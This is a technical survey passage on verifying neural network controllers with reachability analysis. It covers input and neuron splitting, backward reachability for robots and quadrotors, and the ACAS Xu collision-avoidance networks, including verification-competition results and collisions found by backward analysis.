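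The table also compares the closed-loop greedy partitioner with a uniform grid, a comparison missing from the original work on that partitioner. The greedy rule did worse. At the coarse setting, it took more than four times as long as the uniform grid and returned an area over three times as large. The measure may partly explain this, because the greedy rule chooses to split cells that extend beyond a box around simulated states, while the area of a union also counts looseness inside that box.

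### Many cells at once

To follow many cells in parallel on a graphics processor, Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2024), in *immrax*, rebuilt their tools in JAX, a numerical library from Google that compiles Python code for such processors. For the vehicle, immrax uses a tighter bound from *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023). This bound combines CROWN's linear functions with bounds on the plant's derivatives, so that a correcting command can cancel some of the drift it corrects. (*Closing the Loop* still classes immrax as a tool that analyses the network and plant separately.)

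The timing test used uniform grids of starting cells and Euler integration. Times are in seconds.

| Cells | 2023 tool, ordinary processor | immrax, ordinary processor | immrax, graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.011 | 0.018 |
| 16 | 0.690 | 0.143 | 0.021 |
| 256 | 11.0 | 1.44 | 0.049 |
| 1,296 | 55.8 | 11.1 | 0.198 |

On the graphics processor, 1,296 cells took only 11 times as long as one cell, compared with over a thousand times as long with the older tool. There is therefore less reason to choose cells carefully when a uniform grid fits on the processor, as a grid with six cells per axis does in four dimensions. In twelve dimensions, six cells per axis would make about two billion cells. The faster runs also relied on immrax, which did not bound rounding errors in 2024.

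JAX can also differentiate the computed bounds, so an optimiser can adjust a controller to keep its boxes small instead of splitting them. Harapanahalli and colleagues used this to find a swing-up controller for a pendulum whose torque could be wrong by 2%. The optimisation took 2.6 seconds after 148 seconds of setup and compilation. The controller was a linear feedback law added to a planned sequence of torques, not a network.

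*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (Shen and Chou, 2026) applies the same approach to sets that can slant. Its tool, DiffReach, describes the current state as a linear function of the starting state and time, plus an interval for the remaining error. In one test, cutting the input into eight cells reduced the volume from 91.9 to 27.6 and increased the running time only from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds.

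### When more cells don't help

Splitting quickly becomes impractical when expansion is strong. If boxes grow at rate c, halving every side keeps them below their original width for only ln 2/c seconds. At c = 3 per second, that is 0.23 seconds, slightly less than one control interval of the vehicle, and each halving multiplies the number of cells by 16. Keeping every box no wider than the original for the full 1.25 seconds would take about 3.3 million cells. The contraction-guided algorithm would reach its depth limit long before that and let the boxes grow.

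The width limits also need tuning. If they are too small, the algorithm cuts everything at the start and produces a uniform grid, and if they are too large, it never cuts. It also doesn't consider where the obstacles are, so it may cut a wide cell that is nowhere near one. For the vehicle, immrax proved that the runs avoid the obstacle on every grid that Harapanahalli and colleagues plotted, and the finer grids only tightened a set that was already safe.

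Even with many cells, a poor propagator can give loose bounds. Shen and Chou ran immrax on a quadrotor with twelve states, and in up to 95% of cases the boxes it computed grew until the numbers overflowed and the volume became infinite. Splitting the starting set into 64 cells still left the bounds very loose. DiffReach gave much tighter sets in a similar time.

Splitting helped DiffReach less on a planar arm with ten joints, all with uncertain velocities. With 512 cells, the computed range of the hand's position narrowed by 13% in one direction and 27% in the other, and the run took seven times as long. Halving each of the ten velocity ranges once would take 1,024 cells.

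On longer quadrotor runs, Shen and Chou split only the roll, pitch and yaw angles, which gave eight cells. At five times the original horizon, splitting reduced the median volume of the computed set from 18.6 to 6.2 times that of a sampled set. These medians exclude runs whose computed set was infinite, and splitting reduced the share of such runs from 42% to 24%.

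## A ground robot near obstacles: splitting when working backwards in time

Forward analysis follows a set of starting states and checks whether it ever meets an obstacle. Backward analysis starts at the obstacle and finds the states from which this controller would drive the robot into it. If none of those states is in the starting set, the robot is safe.

Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, tried both on a ground robot that moves in a plane. The robot's state is its position, and the network commands a velocity along each axis. With one-second steps, the next position is the current position plus the command. The obstacle fills the square from −1 to 1 on both axes. The network has two hidden layers of ten neurons and was trained to steer the robot from left to right, passing above the obstacle if the robot is above the horizontal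 axis and below the obstacle otherwise.

### When runs pass on both sides

If the starting box lies entirely above the axis, every run passes above the obstacle, and forward analysis proves the robot safe. If the box is centred on the axis, some runs pass above the obstacle and others below. A single box that contains both groups also contains the obstacle between them, so forward analysis reports a possible collision even though no run collides.

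Splitting the starting set doesn't easily fix this. Rober and colleagues ran Reach-LP, the forward method used on the double integrator, with a 4-by-4 grid of starting cells. The grid has a cut exactly along the axis where the training commands change direction, but the trained network may change direction along a slightly different line. A cell that straddles that line still produces runs that go both ways. Because a ReLU network is continuous, the positions the robot can reach from one cell form a single connected piece. If runs from that cell pass the obstacle on both sides, the piece bends around the obstacle like a horseshoe, and a box around it covers the space between its arms.

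### Two sets instead of an inverse

For a plant without a network, engineers can often switch from forward to backward analysis with a change of variables. A network generally has no inverse. ReLU returns zero for every negative input, and a layer's weights can map many inputs to the same output. The saturating controller f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x−1) outputs 1 for every x above 1, so working backwards from a command of 1 gives an infinitely large set. (An earlier backward method, which researchers applied to the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, alters the network beforehand.)

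Rober and colleagues avoid inverting the network by using two sets. The backreachable set contains every state from which some command within the actuator's limits reaches the target. It depends on the plant and the limits but not on the network. The backprojection set contains every state from which the network's own command reaches the target. The backprojection set always lies inside the backreachable set, which is bounded, so they can run CROWN on the backreachable set in the usual forward direction.

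For a linear plant, one step backwards works as follows.

1. For each coordinate of the state, solve two linear programs to find the smallest and largest values from which an allowed command can reach the target. This gives a box around the backreachable set.
2. Cut the box into cells, and run CROWN on each cell to bound the command between two linear functions of the state.
3. In each cell, solve two more linear programs per coordinate to find the smallest and largest values from which some command between CROWN's lines reaches the target. Discard the cell if there are none.
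4. Draw a box around everything that remains, and use it as the target for the step before.

For example, the cart from the first section has next state x − f(x)/2 and commands between 0 and 1. Suppose the target, a danger zone, is [0.5, 1]. An allowed command can move the cart by at most 0.5, so the backreachable set is [0.5, 1.5]. On that interval, CROWN bounds the command between x/2 + 0.25 and 1, so the next state lies between x − 0.5 and 0.75x − 0.125. The next state can be 0.5 or more only if x is at least 0.83, which leaves [0.83, 1.5]. Splitting the backreachable set at x = 1 makes CROWN exact on both halves and leaves [1, 1.5], the true backprojection set.

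| Set | Which commands must reach the target | Example, before the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Backreachable | some allowed command | [0.5, 1.5] |
| Outer backprojection | some command between CROWN's lines | [0.83, 1.5] |
| True backprojection | the network's command | [1, 1.5] |
| Inner backprojection | every command between CROWN's lines | [1, 1.5] |

Certifying that the robot avoids an obstacle requires an outer set, which includes every state that leads to a collision. Certifying that it reaches a goal requires an inner set, which includes only states that reach the goal. Using the wrong set makes the certificate unsound. Everett and colleagues' 2021 method could already compute inner sets, so the new contribution was computing outer sets.

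### Certifying the robot

Rober and colleagues worked backwards over nine time steps, splitting each backreachable set into a 4-by-4 grid of cells. Each cell required two linear programs for each of the two coordinates, so the run solved 2 × 2 × 16 × 9 = 576 programs, which took 2.35 seconds. Forward analysis took 0.5 seconds but failed. Because the controller steers the robot away from the obstacle, the backreachable sets stayed close to the obstacle and never touched the starting box.

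They also trained a faulty controller that steers towards the obstacle along one diagonal. Its fifth and sixth backward sets overlapped the starting box, so the method correctly did not certify it, although an overlap alone doesn't prove that a collision will happen.

The sets don't depend on where the robot starts, so an engineer can compute them once and check any number of starting boxes against them. However, they cover only the robot's position at one-second intervals. A robot that moved from (−1.1, 0.3) to (−0.1, 1.3) in one step would pass through a corner of the obstacle, although both positions are outside it.

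The wrapping effect also makes errors accumulate when working backwards. A refined version of the method adds constraints that require each state to pass through all the later sets and end in the original target. On the double integrator, this reduced the error after five steps by 88%, from 21.96 to 2.74, and increased the running time from 1.35 to 3.38 seconds. The 88% reduction is the paper's headline figure, but the robot's certificate used the simpler version.

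### Cutting where the estimate is loosest

A uniform grid wastes cells on parts of the backreachable set that are far from the backprojection set. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) replaces the grid with a guided partitioner.

1. Sample states from the backreachable set, simulate them, and draw a box Q around those that reach the target.
2. Take the cell that extends furthest from Q. If it contains successful samples, cut it so that they all end up on one side. Otherwise, cut it in half.
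3. Stop cutting a cell if no state in it satisfies the constraints or if it is already very small.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the cells reach a set budget or none needs cutting.

Q plays the same role as the sample boundary for the robot arm, where the greedy partitioner had to compare output bounds with sampled outputs. Here the partitioner can compare the cells with the answer directly, because both are sets of states.

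On the double integrator, guided cuts took 2 seconds to reach the lowest error that this kind of splitting can achieve. A uniform 12-by-12 grid had a larger error after 5 seconds. The ground robot needed only 12 guided cells and 2.0 seconds, but that saving is small, and the method had also changed in other ways.

The difference was much larger on a quadrotor model with six states, three for position and three for velocity. The coarsest uniform grid that proved it safe had five pieces per axis, or 15,625 cells. The original software took 3,796 seconds on this grid. Solving the linear programs more efficiently and skipping those that couldn't change the answer reduced the time to 1,365 seconds. Switching to guided cuts, with a budget of 750 cells, then reduced it to 28 seconds, so the partitioner alone made the proof almost 50 times faster.

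The first backward set for the quadrotor lay entirely inside the target. Any state that enters the target in one step is therefore already in it, so a run that starts outside can never enter. One step of computation gives a guarantee for all future time, as it did for the cart's invariant set. But the target also limits each component of velocity to between −1 and 1, so the proof doesn't rule out the quadrotor flying through the obstacle at a higher speed. The simulated runs all went around it.

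### Splitting the target as well

With guided cuts, the error on the double integrator stopped falling at a level well above zero, because cutting the current backreachable set tightens CROWN's lines only for the current step. For later steps on the way to the target, the linear programs reuse lines that CROWN computed over a whole backward set. Those lines stay loose however finely the partitioner cuts the states two steps from the target.

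*A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and colleagues, 2022) removes this limit by splitting the target too. The method works backwards from each piece separately and takes the union of the results. A smaller target leads to smaller sets at every step, so CROWN's lines fit more closely throughout.

The comparison used the double integrator over five steps, with errors averaged over five targets. With an uncut target and 144 guided cells in each backreachable set, the error stayed at its limit. Cutting the target into 16 pieces, with nine cells per backreachable set, kept the total at 144 cells per step but brought the error close to zero. For the same computation time, the hybrid strategy reduced the error by nearly a factor of ten. Cutting only the target worked worst, because even a small target can have a large backreachable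 set.

Replacing the boxes with rectangles that can rotate did not remove the limit, even with 100 guided cells. The paper doesn't test the hybrid strategy on the ground robot or the quadrotor. On the quadrotor, halving the target once along every axis would require 64 separate backward analyses.

### A flaw in the robot's heading

Rober and colleagues also analysed a nonlinear version of the ground robot, whose network commands a speed and a heading. For this plant they replaced the linear programs with mixed-integer programs, which restrict some variables to whole numbers. The mixed-integer programs can represent each ReLU exactly as on or off, so there is no need to cut cells to tighten the network's bounds. The remaining error comes from the straight-line pieces that approximate the plant's curves and from the boxes around each set.

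The analysis proved the robot safe for nine steps from a starting box to the left of the obstacle, but the backward sets also stretched out to the right because of how the network represents direction. Headings of 0 and 2π both mean "right". The network should output a heading near 0 just above the horizontal axis and near 2π just below it. Since the network is continuous, it must output π, which means "left", somewhere in between. To the right of the obstacle, that heading sends the robot straight back into it.

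If the headings had run from −π to π, the same flaw would have appeared on the left, in the path of the starting box. A forward analysis from that box would not have needed to cover the area where the flaw actually occurred.

### Choosing between inputs and neurons

All these methods cut sets of states, which becomes impractical when a network has hundreds of inputs. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) can therefore cut either an input or the range of a neuron. It applies to Bernstein networks, in which each neuron's activation function is a learned polynomial instead of a ReLU. Over its interval, a polynomial in Bernstein form always lies between its smallest and largest coefficients. A short calculation gives new coefficients for any smaller interval, so bounding each neuron again after a cut is quick.

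BernBRS computes inner and outer sets in the same run. It bounds the output between two linear functions over each piece. If even the less favourable bound meets the target condition, the whole piece belongs to both sets. If even the more favourable bound fails, BernBRS discards the piece. Otherwise, it works backwards from the target condition to narrow the piece, then cuts it.

To choose a cut, BernBRS divides the gap between the output's upper and lower bounds into contributions from individual neurons. Neuron j contributes θⱼ, the gap between its own two lines multiplied by its effect on the output. Halving the neuron's range shrinks the gap between its lines to about a quarter, which saves about ¾θⱼ. Halving input i narrows many neurons at once but each by less. If input i accounts for a share Sⱼᵢ of neuron j's range, the estimated saving is

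Σⱼ θⱼ[1 − (1 − Sⱼᵢ/2)²].

BernBRS makes whichever cut has the larger estimated saving. Suppose every neuron contributes 1 and every input has an equal share. With 17 inputs and 128 neurons, halving an input's range saves about 7.4, while halving a neuron's range saves 0.75. With 784 inputs and 100 neurons, halving an input's range saves only 0.13, so halving a neuron's range is better.

When there are many inputs, a neuron's incoming value also stays close to its average for nearly all of them. BernBRS can therefore restrict several neurons to narrow central ranges in one operation and keep the rare exceptions as separate pieces. Doing this for ten neurons produces at most 21 pieces, whereas cutting each neuron's range in three independently would produce 59,049.

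Albool and Shoukry tested this on image classifiers with 784 or 3,072 inputs and up to 2.3 million parameters. They also adapted the CROWN-based method of Rober and colleagues to Bernstein networks, extended it to compute inner sets, and gave it about as much time as BernBRS. The adapted method found no inner set in any of 108 runs, and in 105 of them its outer set was the entire input box. This is unsurprising because it typically used 4,096 cells, which are only enough to halve 12 of the 784 inputs once each. BernBRS made about 400 cuts per run, and its inner sets covered between 2% and 85% of the true set on average, depending on the network.

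This comparison favours neuron splitting, because the competing method could split only inputs. Other methods can split ReLU neurons too, but Albool and Shoukry left them out because the published versions of those methods don't support Bernstein networks.

They also analysed a controller for HalfCheetah, a simulated legged robot with 17 states. The robot fell over in eight of 50 test runs, and they examined five of these falls. For each fall, they went back 1 to 20 steps (up to one second) and computed which nearby states lead to it. The robot is certain to fall from any state in the inner set, and certain to avoid that fall from any state outside the outer set.

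These guarantees apply to a linear approximation of the simulator around each recorded fall. The approximation can fail when a foot touches or leaves the ground. In four of the five cases the approximate path stayed close to the recorded one, but in the fifth it drifted from it by more than the half-width of the smaller of the two boxes of states tested. On this system 99.6% of the cuts were input cuts, so being able to cut neurons made little difference.

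### Sets that can bend

The horseshoe of positions around the obstacle needs many boxes but could be a single set in a more flexible representation. A hybrid zonotope is the set of all points

c + Gξ + Hη, with Aξ + Bη = b,

where the entries of ξ range from −1 to 1 and each entry of η is either −1 or 1. For any fixed choice of η the points form a convex set, so k two-valued entries can describe up to 2ᵏ convex pieces at once. One such entry is enough to represent an unstable ReLU exactly, with one value for "on" and the other for "off".

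In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) use this for networks with an internal memory. They build the set of all pairs of a starting state and the state reached from it after a given number of steps. Restricting the later state to a target gives the exact backprojection set, and restricting the starting state gives the exact forward set, both without a grid or an inverse.

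The difficulty now depends on the number of unstable neurons rather than the number of cells. Checking whether a hybrid zonotope intersects another set requires solving a mixed-integer program, whose worst-case running time doubles with each binary variable. Zhang and Xu therefore let the user limit how many unstable ReLUs the set represents exactly, and raising this limit never enlarges the set. They choose the ReLUs whose triangular relaxation has the largest area (−lu/2 for an input between l and u) and relax the rest.

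Their main example is a four-state system of two carts joined by springs. One small network imitates the carts and another imitates the controller, so the guarantee covers the learned model of the carts. By the fifth time step, nine neurons were unstable, which allows at most 512 pieces. They don't report running times.

| Method | Test system | States | Cells or pieces | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
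| Uniform grid | ground robot | 2 | 16 per step | 2.35 s |
| Guided cuts | ground robot | 2 | 12 per step | 2.0 s |
| Uniform grid | quadrotor | 6 | 15,625 | 1,365 s |
| Guided cuts | quadrotor | 6 | up to 750 | 28 s |
| BernBRS | linearised HalfCheetah | 17 | 3,898 (median) | 3.7 min (mean) |
| Hybrid zonotopes | two carts | 4 | no grid | not reported |

The times were measured on different hardware and for different tasks. BernBRS ran on a GPU and computed both inner and outer sets, while the methods of Rober and colleagues ran on a CPU and computed only outer sets.

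Zhang and Xu argue that forward analysis is generally better for proving safety, because the starting set is usually much smaller than the region a backward analysis has to cover. The ground robot example doesn't contradict this, because forward analysis failed there due to the boxes, and a hybrid zonotope could match the horseshoe shape. They recommend backward analysis when a safety check fails and an engineer needs to know which starting states led to the failure. For the carts, they computed every state in the starting box that leads to a chosen unsafe region at the fifth time step, along with the sequences of states in between.

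## Aircraft collision avoidance: the ACAS Xu networks alone and in flight

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises which way to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its designers computed the advice offline and stored it in a large lookup table, and researchers then trained neural networks to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, call these prototype networks one of the most popular benchmarks for network verification. Most studies check the networks one decision at a time, but Bak and Tran followed whole encounters to see whether the aircraft stayed apart.

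### Five inputs and five advisories

Each network receives five numbers:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder, up to 60,760 feet (about 18.5 kilometres)
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading, also relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed, from 100 to 1,200 feet per second
- the intruder's speed, from 0 to 1,200 feet per second.

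Two more quantities, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which network runs. The previous advisory has five possible values and the system uses nine values for the time, from 0 to 100 seconds, so there are 45 networks. Each has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons. The network scores five advisories, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. "Clear of conflict" means that no turn is needed, a weak left or right turn changes the heading by 1.5° per second, and a strong left or right turn changes it by 3° per second.

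Researchers usually check ten properties that came with Reluplex, an early solver for ReLU networks. Four of them show the range.

| Property | Situation | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder far away and much slower | Clear of conflict scores at most 1,500 |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | Clear of conflict does not get the worst score |
| 3 | Intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and approaching head-on | The network does not choose clear of conflict |
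| 7 | Any position and speed, with large vertical separation | The network never chooses a strong turn |

### Symbolic intervals and bisection

ReluVal, a verifier Wang and colleagues built in 2018, combines a propagator called symbolic interval analysis with repeated bisection. For each neuron, the propagator keeps two linear expressions in the network's inputs, a lower and an upper bound on the neuron's value. If the neuron is always on, both expressions pass through unchanged, and if it is always off, both become zero. If it is unstable, the lower expression becomes zero, and ReluVal keeps the upper expression if it is positive throughout the cell and otherwise replaces it with its largest value there.

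For the saturating controller ReLU(x) − ReLU(x−1), with x in [0, 2], symbolic intervals keep the expression x for the first neuron. The second neuron is unstable, and its upper expression x − 1 can be negative, so its bounds become the constants 0 and 1. The output is then bounded by x − 1 and x, which gives [−1, 2], no better than IBP. After a cut at x = 1, both neurons are stable on each half, and the bounds are exact, while IBP still gives [0, 2]. Symbolic intervals therefore gain most from splitting when it makes neurons stable.

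ReluVal uses these bounds in a branch-and-bound search. Before halving an undecided cell along one input, it runs the network at the cell's centre to look for a counterexample.

To choose which input to cut, ReluVal works backwards through the network and bounds how fast the output can change with each input. An unstable ReLU can have slope 0 or 1, so it contributes the interval [0, 1]. ReluVal multiplies each bound by the width of the cell in that input, which makes an angle in radians comparable with a distance in feet, and cuts the input with the largest product. Compared with cutting the inputs in turn, this rule made the tree of cuts only 11% shallower on average, but it reduced the running time by up to 96%, because the number of cells can double with every extra level.

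The same slopes sometimes make a cut unnecessary. If the output always rises or always falls as one input increases, its extremes occur at the two ends of that input's range. ReluVal then checks only those two values, which reduced the running time by another 17% on average.

### ReluVal against Reluplex

Reluplex reasons about which ReLUs are on and which are off. Wang and colleagues compared the two programs on the ten original properties and five new ones. The table gives some of the results, with times totaled over all the networks tested.

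| Property | Networks | Reluplex | ReluVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | over 123 hours, unfinished | 4.1 hours |
| 2 | 34 | 34.3 hours | 32.6 hours |
| 3 | 42 | 9.7 hours | 5.3 hours |
| 4 | 42 | 3.9 hours | 7.4 minutes |
| 6 | 1 | 61.2 hours | 47 seconds |
| 7 | 1 | over 24 hours, unfinished | 2.6 hours |

The paper reports that ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex, but the speedup ranged from almost nothing on property 2 to more than 20,000 times on one of the new properties. ReluVal took about 49 hours for all 15 properties, and Reluplex took at least 420. Property 2 accounted for two thirds of ReluVal's time. Some of the speedup probably came from checking cells in parallel on several processor cores, which is hard to do with a solver like Reluplex.

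Wang and colleagues also tested a well-known gradient-based attack on 40 cases where a violation existed. Even with 50 random starting points, the attack found violations in only 24 cases, while ReluVal found them in all 40.

### What the slope does not measure

An input can strongly affect the output without making the bounds loose. For this reason, Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* that choosing cuts by slope is generally inefficient. The bound on the slope may be loose, and the network may reach that slope only in a tiny part of the cell, if at all. They recommend choosing the cut that reduces the error from unstable ReLUs, because these neurons make the output bounds loose.

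For example, take the function 3x₁ + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₂−1), with x₁ in [0, 1] and x₂ in [0, 2]. Its true range is [0, 4], and symbolic intervals give [−1, 5]. The slope in x₁ is 3 and the width is 1, so the product is 3. For x₂, the slope is at most 1 and the width is 2, so the product is 2. The rule therefore cuts x₁, and the union of the two bounds is still [−1, 5]. Cutting x₂ at 1 would have made the bounds exact. (ReluVal's check for inputs that only raise or only lower the output would catch this case, but it doesn't help with an input whose slope can change sign.)

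Rubies-Royo and colleagues bound each neuron with linear programs. They replace an unstable ReLU with the triangle between zero, the line y = z and the chord, where z is the neuron's input and y its output. In a linear program, the shadow price of a constraint is the rate at which the best value changes when the constraint moves. The faces of the input cell are among the constraints, so their shadow prices give the rate at which moving each face inwards would tighten the bounds on a neuron. Standard solvers return shadow prices along with the solution, so obtaining them takes almost no extra computation. In the example, the only unstable neuron takes x₂ − 1 as its input, so the faces for x₁ have a shadow price of zero and the rule cuts x₂.

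The triangles have another advantage over CROWN. A smaller cell gives smaller triangles, so cutting a cell never loosens their bounds, whereas CROWN's bounds can get looser. But every bound on every neuron requires solving a linear program. Rubies-Royo and colleagues still report that their rule considerably reduced the number of cells and the running time on ACAS Xu compared with choosing by slope.

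A shadow price is only a local estimate. It predicts the effect of moving one face of a cell slightly, but a cut moves that face halfway across the cell and can make some neurons stable.

### Cutting inputs or neurons

A verifier can also branch on a neuron, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. This is better than splitting the inputs when the boundary between the two cases runs diagonally. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on the unit square. A ten-by-ten grid leaves the neuron unstable in the ten cells along the diagonal, and a finer grid leaves more such cells, although they are smaller. Branching on the neuron splits the square into two triangles, x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ ≤ x₂, and the neuron is linear on each. The pieces are no longer boxes, so the propagator has to use the extra constraint.

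Cutting an input can tighten the bounds on all 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network at once, while branching on a neuron settles only that neuron. Cutting each of the five inputs into quarters gives 1,024 cells. Branching on ten neurons can give as many cases, and the large input boxes in properties such as property 7 probably leave far more than ten neurons unstable.

With many uncertain inputs, branching on neurons has the advantage over splitting the input set, as in the BernBRS example with 784 inputs. If each pixel of an image can change only slightly, most neurons may stay either on or off, and branching on the rest can finish quickly.

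Current tools reflect this trade-off. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA List, splits the input set for small networks and branches on neurons in larger ReLU networks. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, does both at once. In 2025, α,β-CROWN's developers added a step that works with either kind of branching and removes parts of a cell where no counterexample can exist.

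### ACAS Xu in the verification competitions

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the format in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample.

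The ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 instances. It tests properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved every instance within the 116-second limit. They proved the property in 139 instances and found counterexamples in the other 47. On most instances, each of the three took less than six seconds.

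| Tool | Splitting | Properties proved | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | inputs and neurons | 139 | 47 |
| PyRAT | inputs on small networks | 139 | 47 |
| Vibecheck | branch and bound | 139 | 47 |
| CORA | inputs and neurons | 137 | 47 |
| Agate | inputs | 85 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | none | 54 | 38 |

The last two rows show how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple first searches for a counterexample and then bounds the output using CROWN with optimised slopes, but it never splits. It proved 54 properties. Agate, an unfinished tool, uses only IBP for its bounds but splits the inputs, and it proved 85. (A bug made Agate's counterexamples invalid, so the zero in its last column doesn't reflect the method.)

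The scores don't always measure proofs. The tool SobolBox estimates the range of the outputs from samples and an optimiser, and answers "safe" if it finds no violation. All 115 of its "safe" answers on ACAS Xu were correct and earned full points, but none was a proof. Under these rules, a guess raises a tool's expected score if it is more than 94% likely to be right.

Vibecheck came second overall. Its developers had the AI coding tool Claude Code write it over two months. It gave no wrong answers on ACAS Xu, but that doesn't prove that its code is sound.

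Since the original instances have become easy, researchers have made harder ones from the same networks. Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. Its 2026 benchmark combines rewritten ACAS Xu and image networks with some of the originals. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances, while PyRAT solved 94.

### What property 3 leaves open

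Property 3 requires the network to advise a turn when the intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching. It applies when the aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet per second, the intruder's is at least 960, and they are at most 1,800 feet apart. They will meet in less than a second, and in that time a strong turn moves the aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet. If both are at the same altitude, then whatever the network advises, they will pass within 500 feet of each other, which counts as a near mid-air collision.

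A network can therefore satisfy property 3 and still have given the bad advice that brought the aircraft so close together. Violating a property is not necessarily dangerous either. Property 2 fails if "clear of conflict" gets the worst score for a distant, slow intruder, but an unnecessary turn at that distance may do no harm. None of the ten properties covers what happens after the first advisory.

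### Following the aircraft forwards

Julian and Kochenderfer tracked where the aircraft could go under Horizontal CAS, a simpler relative of ACAS Xu. Their method covers all the relative positions and headings with cells and bounds the networks' scores over each one. An advisory counts as possible in a cell unless the bounds rule it out. For each possible advisory, the method computes where the aircraft could be at the next step and marks every cell that this region touches. It repeats this until there are no new cells to mark. If none of the marked cells contains a collision, the system is safe.

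According to Bak and Tran, the analysis used 74 million cells and took 227 hours of processor time, most of it spent bounding the networks. That is about 11 milliseconds per cell. The analysis could allow for sensor errors, inexact turns and pilots who react late. But the networks had half as many neurons per layer as those of ACAS Xu, and both aircraft flew at fixed speeds, 200 and 185 feet per second.

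Marking whole cells also adds states that no aircraft can reach, so a marked collision cell may be a false alarm. Clavière and colleagues extended the symbolic interval approach to the full ACAS Xu networks, and another team used a more flexible type of set. Bak and Tran point out that both teams demonstrated their methods only on particular scenarios with small sets of starting states.

### Rounding the state and working backwards

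Bak and Tran change the controller so that they don't have to bound the networks. Before a network runs, they round the state to a representative point of its cell. Every state in the cell then produces the same advisory, which they find by running the network once. This works for a network of any size or type, as long as it has few inputs.

They also work backwards from the collisions, so they start from far fewer cells. With position cells 500 feet wide, four cells cover every position within 500 feet of the intruder, while the system's full range would take about 46,000. Finding the states that lead to a collision is a backprojection problem, like the one for the ground robot, but the motion here is easier to reverse because, during a turn at a fixed rate, the state one second earlier is an exact linear function of the current state.

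For each cell of collision states and each advisory that could have led there, the method works as follows.

1. Compute the set of states one second earlier from which that advisory leads to the cell.
2. Find all the rounded states that this set touches, and run the networks on them.
3. Keep the parts where a network gives the required advisory. If all parts qualify, keep the set whole. Otherwise, split it along the cell boundaries.
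4. Repeat from step 1 for each remaining set.
5. Stop when nothing remains, or when a set includes a starting state, with the intruder still beyond 60,760 feet.

If nothing remains for any collision cell, the rounded system is safe. If the method reaches a starting state, Bak and Tran replay the encounter with the original networks and no rounding. The counterexample is real if the aircraft collide in the replay; otherwise, they make the cells smaller and try again. They prove that this procedure eventually either finds a real collision or shows that some rounded version is safe.

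### Collisions under ideal conditions

The analysis assumes perfect sensors and an aircraft that follows every advisory instantly and exactly. Both aircraft fly at constant speed, and the intruder never turns. Real encounters are harder, so a collision found under these assumptions is strong evidence against the networks.

The first attempt covered all speeds and headings. It used steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5°, which gave 1,267,200 cells of collision states. On a server with 128 virtual processors, the method usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the aircraft also collided in the replay with the original networks.

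In one encounter, the aircraft was slow and the intruder was fast. The network advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the aircraft did not have enough time to get out of the way. A longer range might prevent this.

In another encounter, the intruder was approaching from behind and the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path, but the network turned the aircraft back into it. A study that only counts collisions with and without the system could miss this fault, because a system can prevent many collisions overall and still cause some.

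A third encounter lasted 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right, just as the intruder's direction jumped from −π to π. Both numbers mean "directly behind", but the network receives them as opposite ends of a range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision. The ground robot had a similar problem with headings of 0 and 2π.

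Current verifiers can prove or disprove all 186 standard instances on these same 45 networks. But a network that satisfied every standard property could still have led to these collisions, because the properties constrain single advisories and a collision depends on a sequence of them.

Random simulation also found collisions, but not the more surprising ones. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million random encounters produced 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, because the timing of the vertical approach also had to be right. Across 150 million simulations at different altitudes, the fastest aircraft to collide was flying at 343 feet per second, while the backward analysis found a collision at 964 feet per second.

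### A proof for fast aircraft

Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft, so Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With cells half as wide in position and speed, they proved the rounded system safe by checking 3.7 million cells in about 32 minutes. The proof failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and using smaller cells led them to the real collision at 964 feet per second. Restricting the intruder to low speeds, instead of requiring a fast aircraft, didn't make the system safe either.

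They also applied the method to ACAS Xu at the fixed speeds from the Horizontal CAS study. They proved the rounded system safe in 60.6 seconds on 128 virtual processors, or about two processor-hours, compared with 227 processor-hours for the forward analysis. But the forward analysis also covered networks without rounding and could allow for errors in sensing and turning.

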